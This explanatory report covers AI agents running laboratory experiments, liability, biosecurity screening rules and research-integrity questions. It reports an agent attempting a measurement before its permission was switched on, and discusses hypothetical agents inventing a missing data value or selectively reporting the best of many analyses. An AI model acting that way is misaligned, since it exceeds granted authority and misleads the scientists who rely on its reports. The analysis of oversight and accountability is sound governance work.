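On 20 November 2026, chemists at the University of Toronto described an experiment in which a researcher approved a whole campaign of measurements in advance and an AI agent chose which to make next. At one point the agent worked for more than eight hours without a message from anyone. It never controlled the instrument directly, and people prepared every sample. The terms of such an approval also matter if someone is injured or a result is false, because any responsibility falls on people and organisations, not on the software.

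### A campaign with limits

The Toronto team wanted to turn a simple chemical, p-toluidine, into a dye molecule. The reaction needs an oxidant, and the wrong one uses up the starting material without making much dye. According to *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, the agent considered what the laboratory had available and proposed testing six oxidant systems in four amounts each. Four controls brought the total to 28 samples. Chemists reviewed the plan, and people prepared the samples.

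The agent then had to decide which samples to measure, because the instrument takes only one at a time. The instrument separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them by their mass and how they absorb light.

The agent drafted the limits of the campaign from the researcher's requirements. These limits covered the objective, the method, the permitted samples, the volume of each injection into the instrument and the maximum number of injections. The researcher approved them and, as a separate step, switched on the agent's permission to act. The agent could then choose measurements and interpret the results without further approval. The researcher could withdraw permission at any time or use an emergency stop.

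Software checked every request from the agent against these limits and the state of the instrument. The agent used its tools 465 times, and the software blocked or delayed 12 of its requests. Most of the 12 were duplicates or scheduling conflicts, but in one case the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had switched on its permission. The software blocked the attempt, and the agent then posted a request for the researcher to review.

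Potassium permanganate made the most dye in the campaign. The best samples from the next three oxidant systems gave only about 7% to 8% as much. The agent also detected two samples that had probably failed to transfer properly. A separate analysis of the same data produced the same ranking, and three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye. The team then made a pure sample of the dye, which confirmed the identification.

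The largest amount of permanganate gave the best result, so an even larger amount might have done better. The agent couldn't test this because it could only choose among the 28 samples, none of which contained more, and had no power to order another.

The limits were easy to change. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the team wrote the new number directly into the database. This did no harm, but the formal approval no longer matched what the agent was allowed to do. After an accident, such a mismatch could make it hard to establish who had agreed to what.

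### Replaying the campaign with fewer measurements

Because the researcher asked for all 28 samples, the physical campaign couldn't show whether the agent chose well. The team therefore replayed the campaign with a simulated instrument, which released each sample's stored result only after the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, had picked it.

| Injections allowed | Campaigns that found the best sample | Chance of including it by random choice |
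|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 or more | 14 of 14 | 29% or more |

The agent typically reached the best sample at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. Random order is a weak baseline, though. A chemist or a Bayesian optimiser could also have used the pattern in the samples, and the team tested neither.

The limit also affected how the agent searched. In the one replay that allowed all 28 injections, it worked through the samples in order and didn't reach the best one until the 21st. A person who sets a generous limit as a precaution may get a slower search, so the approved objective should specify whether speed or complete coverage matters more.

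### Why large facilities reject full autonomy

The Toronto laboratory loses a few minutes when an injection is wasted, but at a national X-ray or neutron source, an agent that drives a motor too far can wreck equipment that hundreds of visiting teams share. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, which appeared in January 2026, proposes a scale of autonomy for these facilities but rejects the top level, at which a system forms and tests hypotheses without people.

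It gives two main reasons. A failure can be very expensive, and the experiments vary too much for anyone to test an agent on all of them beforehand. Visiting teams also get only 48 to 96 hours on an instrument, so they can't spare the time to train an agent there.

The paper also warns that an agent looking for surprising data could spend its time studying a detector fault, because a broken detector produces very surprising data. The proposed remedy is to make the agent check the instrument before it treats a strange result as a discovery.

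Level 4, the highest level the paper accepts, lets an agent manage a campaign across many samples while a person can veto major changes. The Toronto agent came close to this level. Under the proposal, an agent would first have to pass a test in a simulation of the instrument. Facilities would then use level 4 only for routine work, such as mapping how a material changes with temperature, and keep closer human checks on experiments that could fail in unknown ways.

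The paper also suggests a rule for who pays when an agent breaks something. It uses the probability P that the simulation had given to what actually happened:

Gap = −ln P

A large gap means the simulation gave the event a very low probability. If the gap is above an agreed limit, the facility is liable because its simulation was misleading. Otherwise the user is liable, because the simulated probability was fair warning. With a limit of 5, the user pays for a collision that was given a 5% probability (a gap of 3.0), and the facility pays for one that was given 0.01% (a gap of 9.2).

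A clear rule would make insurance easier, but under this one a facility could protect itself with a pessimistic simulation that gives every kind of collision a probability of a few per cent. The paper also proposes that the facility should answer for any unsafe command its physical safeguards fail to block. If the simulation predicted a collision and the safeguards failed, the user would be responsible under one rule and the facility under the other. The user and the facility could settle this by contract, but an injured visitor who hasn't signed it could still sue either one.

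### Approving each step or the whole campaign

The simplest way to keep control of an agent is to approve everything it does, but this is slow. At 15 minutes each, 20 measurements take five hours. If each one first needs approval from a researcher who takes an average of 45 minutes to reply, they take 20 hours. During the Toronto team's longest period without a message from the researcher, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. With approval at each step, the instrument would have stood idle for most of that time.

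Frequent approval can also become a formality. If a researcher had been required to approve every tool use in the Toronto campaign, nearly all of the 465 requests would have deserved approval. Few people read the 400th request as carefully as the first, but the record would still show that a human had approved it.

A person who approves a whole campaign makes one decision that is worth time and thought, but they have to foresee what the agent might do within the limits. This was easy in Toronto, because the samples already existed and the agent could only measure them. The software checked whether a request was permitted and whether the instrument was free, but it didn't assess chemical hazards. The team acknowledges this and suggests adding a separate agent to review safety before people approve a campaign. The team also never had to use the emergency stop, so that part of the design remains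 untested.

If an agent can make new substances, the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of ingredients. A list of 40 ingredients contains 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. Someone who approves the list because each ingredient is safe to handle has not meaningfully approved the combinations.

A laboratory can avoid both extremes by matching the approval it requires to the risk of each experiment. Repeating a measurement needs no approval, while a new combination of reactive chemicals needs a chemist's. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* supports this kind of division, with people setting the goals and limits and keeping control of decisions with serious consequences. But software or a fixed rule has to identify those decisions, so a dangerous step that looks routine would go ahead without anyone reviewing it.

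### Checks on DNA orders and cloud laboratories

Biology has the most developed system for checking what a laboratory is about to make. Companies that sell synthetic DNA compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, they check the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes this process from the point of view of a company that does it. Many suppliers follow a shared protocol, but nothing requires the others to, and a supplier that skips the checks can win business from those that do them.

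Comparing sequences with known ones works less well for new designs, because AI can make a protein's sequence look unfamiliar without changing what the protein does. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that redesigned versions of known toxins could get past screening software, although an update then caught most of them.

When an agent places an order, the supplier's customer checks can verify the company that owns the account, but not whether anyone there has read the order. A useful record would list the account holder, the agent and its version, the person who approved the campaign, the limits they approved and any later changes. The Toronto system kept most of this information and linked the agent's actions to a named user, but the increase to 30 injections happened outside the approval process.

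Cloud laboratories need these checks at least as much as DNA suppliers do, because they also carry out the experiment. They have a better chance of noticing that something is wrong than suppliers do, because they see the whole procedure, not just a DNA sequence. No known US, UK or EU law specifically requires cloud laboratories to verify their customers or screen their experiments. The rules on DNA affect them only when they make or buy it.

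### Which biosafety rules are binding

The United States issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024, the White House made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules.

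The replacement came on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software.

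The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must block any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised. For a laboratory run by an agent, this is a stronger safeguard than a rule for staff, because the agent can't get around it by persuasion.

An institution can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers broke the rules. A false statement about compliance can also lead to a claim of defrauding the government.

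*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy's reception, reports that experts consider it useful but incomplete. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary checks to verified ones, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that the policy leaves out short sequences and privately funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it does not address machines already in use, or methods of altering DNA that don't start from synthetic sequences.

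| Place | Measure | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Screening policy of November 2026 | Yes, for recipients of federal life sciences funding. It takes full effect in October 2027 |
| United States | Policy on high-risk life sciences of July 2026 | Yes, for federally funded institutions |
| United States | Bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | No, unless Congress passes them |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | No |
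| European Union | Screening rules in a proposed biotechnology law | No, unless the EU adopts them |

The July policy stops federal funding for experiments that risk making a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways, unless they pass extra review. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that institutions must assess all their life sciences research, including ongoing projects, for these risks and appoint an official to take responsibility. A yearly review may be enough for a human team with a fixed plan, but an AI agent could change its plan overnight, so the institution would need to approve the range of experiments and stop the agent when it left that range.

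US bill S. 3741 would extend screening to every gene synthesis provider, whoever the customer is, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory and require records that investigators can trace (The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*).

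British ministers have considered adding screening to existing law, but The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* describes the current approach as limited to guidance. The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) notes that the European Commission has included screening in its biotechnology proposal. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories.

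Other biosafety laws already bind private laboratories. In Britain and the EU, a laboratory must assess the risks before it works with genetically modified microorganisms, and often has to notify a regulator. US law requires anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register, regardless of who pays for the work. These laws apply equally when an agent designs the experiment.

### An accident in a rented laboratory

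Most accidents in an agent-run laboratory would not involve pathogens. Suppose a German company wants a cheaper rust inhibitor. It builds an agent on a commercial language model, rents time at a cloud laboratory in Germany and pays with a foundation grant. A researcher approves a plan to test 1,000 mixtures drawn from 40 ingredients, each safe to handle on its own. On the third night, the agent combines two that react to form a toxic gas. The next morning, a technician opens the enclosure and suffers lasting lung damage.

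The technician's employer, the cloud laboratory, has the most direct duty. EU law requires employers to assess the risks of a new activity involving hazardous chemicals before the work begins, and to put protective measures in place. Britain has a similar rule. In the United States, an employer must assume that an unknown by-product made in its laboratory is hazardous. Employers can use software to help with these duties but remain responsible for them. The cloud laboratory would have to explain why it accepted mixtures that nobody had assessed, and why the enclosure had no gas sensor.

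The technician can't necessarily sue the employer for its failure. In Germany, compulsory accident insurance pays for injuries at work, and an employee can normally sue the employer only if the harm was intentional. Most US states have a similar system. In Britain, an injured employee can claim a state benefit for industrial injuries even if nobody was at fault, and can also sue the employer for negligence. The employer's liability insurance pays only if the employer is legally liable.

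The technician can also sue the company that ran the campaign. A negligence claim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A chemist who spent five minutes reviewing each of the 780 possible pairs of ingredients would need 65 hours, which would cost €3,900 at €60 an hour. If the campaign has a 1% chance of causing an injury that costs €2 million, the expected harm is €20,000, so the review would be worthwhile even if it caught only half of the dangerous pairs. European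 courts don't usually apply the formula itself, but they consider the same factors.

If the dangerous reaction is in a textbook, the company has a weak defence in arguing that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, because it gave the agent both ingredients and permission to mix them. The defence would be stronger if chemists had not known about the reaction. Blaming the agent is unlikely to work. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot, and the court in the humanities grants case refused to let the US government shift the blame to ChatGPT.

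If the operator were a company without human managers and had no money, the technician could win and still collect nothing from it. A cloud laboratory could guard against this by refusing customers without insurance.

The foundation that paid for the research is the least likely to be liable, because giving money to a project doesn't usually create a duty to supervise its safety. That could change if the foundation chose the experiments, or knew about the danger and insisted that the work continue. Public funders are more likely to punish others than to be held liable themselves. Under the US policy of July 2026, they can withdraw support from institutions that break the rules. National Institutes of Health director Jay Bhattacharya has written that funders will be accountable too, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026),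 but he was referring to evaluating and reporting risks and did not promise compensation for victims.

### The developer and the EU's product liability rules

A negligence claim against the developer of the language model would be difficult, because the technician would have to find out how the developer tested the model and show that it should have done more. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes a claim easier because it doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. The injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it.

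The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market or come into use after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover software.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that depends partly on what the developer offered. If the developer sold the model for controlling chemical robots, people could reasonably expect the model to recognise a well-known dangerous reaction. If the developer sold it as a general assistant and warned customers not to use it for this purpose, the technician's case would be weaker.

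The company may also count as a manufacturer, because it built the agent and the language model is only one component. The directive covers products that a business puts into use itself without selling, so an agent built for internal use isn't obviously excluded. If the company and the developer are both liable, the technician can recover the full amount from either, and the two can then dispute their shares.

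The directive also addresses the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside complicated software. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's log. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

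The developer can still argue that the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific knowledge of the time, although some countries may not allow this defence. It might also point out that the directive doesn't count information as a product. That argument would be fairly good if a person had read a bad recipe and followed it, but it is less convincing when the software sends the recipe straight to a robot. No court has decided the point.

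Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm. The technician's injury qualifies, but the cloud laboratory's ruined robots don't, because the directive excludes property used only for business. The laboratory would have to rely on its contract with the company or on negligence.

If the company had sold the rust inhibitor and it had poisoned a customer, the inhibitor itself would be the defective product, and the company would be liable as its manufacturer. It would make little difference whether a chemist or an AI agent had found the formula.

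British product liability law still follows the older European approach and does not clearly cover software. In the United States, product liability depends mainly on state law, and courts have only begun to consider how it applies to AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the maker of a chatbot to go ahead, but that case concerned a teenager's death, not laboratory equipment.

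### What the EU AI Act exempts

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems and models developed and put into use solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research on AI systems before they reach the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

The first exemption could cover an agent that a university builds to run its own chemistry laboratory. It wouldn't cover the general-purpose language model the agent runs on, because the developer also sells that model for writing emails and computer code. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so it is unclear how far the term includes a company's efforts to improve its own products, as with the rust inhibitor. If that company later used its agent to run a factory too, research would no longer be the agent's sole purpose.

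The exemption makes sense because researchers often build a system to try one idea and change it the following week, and they would struggle to prepare formal documentation for every version. But an experimental agent controlling a furnace can hurt someone just as badly as a commercial one.

Many laboratory agents would face few duties under the Act even without the exemption, because laboratory research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, education and policing. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must still assess and reduce serious risks, even if some of their customers are scientists.

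The exemption also doesn't affect workplace safety, negligence or product liability law. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it doesn't give an injured technician compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier, then withdrew it in 2025. The technician's best claims therefore come from laws that cover machines and chemicals in general.

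### When the product is a false result

A false result may injure nobody, in which case safety law barely applies. Universities and funders deal with it under their rules on research misconduct, which usually depend on what a person knew or intended.

For research funded by the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication is making up data, and falsification includes changing or leaving out data so that the record is inaccurate. To commit misconduct, a person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly and departed significantly from accepted practice. The rule excludes honest error, so a case like the A-Lab's misread X-ray patterns would not count as misconduct.

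Suppose an agent runs an experiment three times, loses one result to a sensor fault and fills the gap with an invented number. The scientist in charge publishes the paper without noticing. The data are fabricated, but the scientist didn't make them up or know about them. The agent produced them, but the rule's test of intent can't sensibly be applied to it. An agent's log might contain the sentence "I will estimate the missing value", which explains how the number got there. Whether software can intend to deceive is a philosophical question, and a university can't punish software in any case.

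Recklessness is the most promising basis for assigning responsibility. The US rule defines it as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A scientist who publishes data invented by an AI agent may have made an honest mistake if they had never seen the agent do this before. That defence is much weaker if they had seen it happen twice and still published the agent's results without checking them.

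The scientist can't check every report, but checking a random sample can uncover invented data. If 3% of an agent's reports contain invented data, checking 20 at random has a 46% chance of finding at least one, and checking 100 has a 95% chance. The checker has to compare the reports with the raw data from the instruments, since a second summary by the same agent could repeat the invented data.

A rule based on knowledge gives scientists a reason not to look at the data, because they can then more easily claim not to have known. Institutions could reduce this incentive by requiring checks and treating a failure to carry them out as a breach in itself. They could also use the log to see whether anybody opened the raw data before publication.

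Sometimes a person's intention is clear from the instructions. If a scientist tells an agent to drop data points until the drug appears to work, the scientist has falsified the result with the agent's help. Many instructions will be more ambiguous. "Find the strongest result" could be an innocent request for a summary, but an agent could follow it by running 20 analyses and reporting only the best. If the drug has no effect and each analysis has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect.

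Journals can retract a paper because its results are unreliable, whether or not anyone is to blame, so they don't have to resolve any of this before they act. Retraction protects other scientists, and other laboratories' software, from relying on the result, but it doesn't determine whether the scientist should lose a job or a grant.

### Who can be an author

Authorship rules are meant to ensure that somebody is responsible for every paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, says an author must contribute substantially to the work, help write or critically revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for all of it. It also says journals shouldn't list AI as an author, because AI can't be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work.

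A scientist who sets the goal, reviews the agent's plan and interprets the results can meet all four conditions, but someone who only obtained the money or provided general supervision cannot. If an agent chose the question, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, there might be no legitimate author, much as an invention can have no legal inventor. In both cases there is pressure to name a person. A laboratory could name a manager who had done almost nothing as the author, and the journal would probably never know.

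In October 2025, a conference organised by scientists at Stanford required an AI system to be the first author of every paper. This helps readers by making the AI's role obvious. The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity also treats hiding the use of AI as an unacceptable practice. But if a figure looks suspicious two years later, the organisers can't hold a language model accountable for its explanation.

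A journal could separate credit from accountability by describing what the AI did and naming at least one person who had checked the evidence and agreed to answer for it. Nobody could inspect every well in an experiment as large as GPT-5's at Ginkgo, with tens of thousands of mixtures, but the named person could state which results they had checked against the raw data, how they had chosen them and how many errors they had found.
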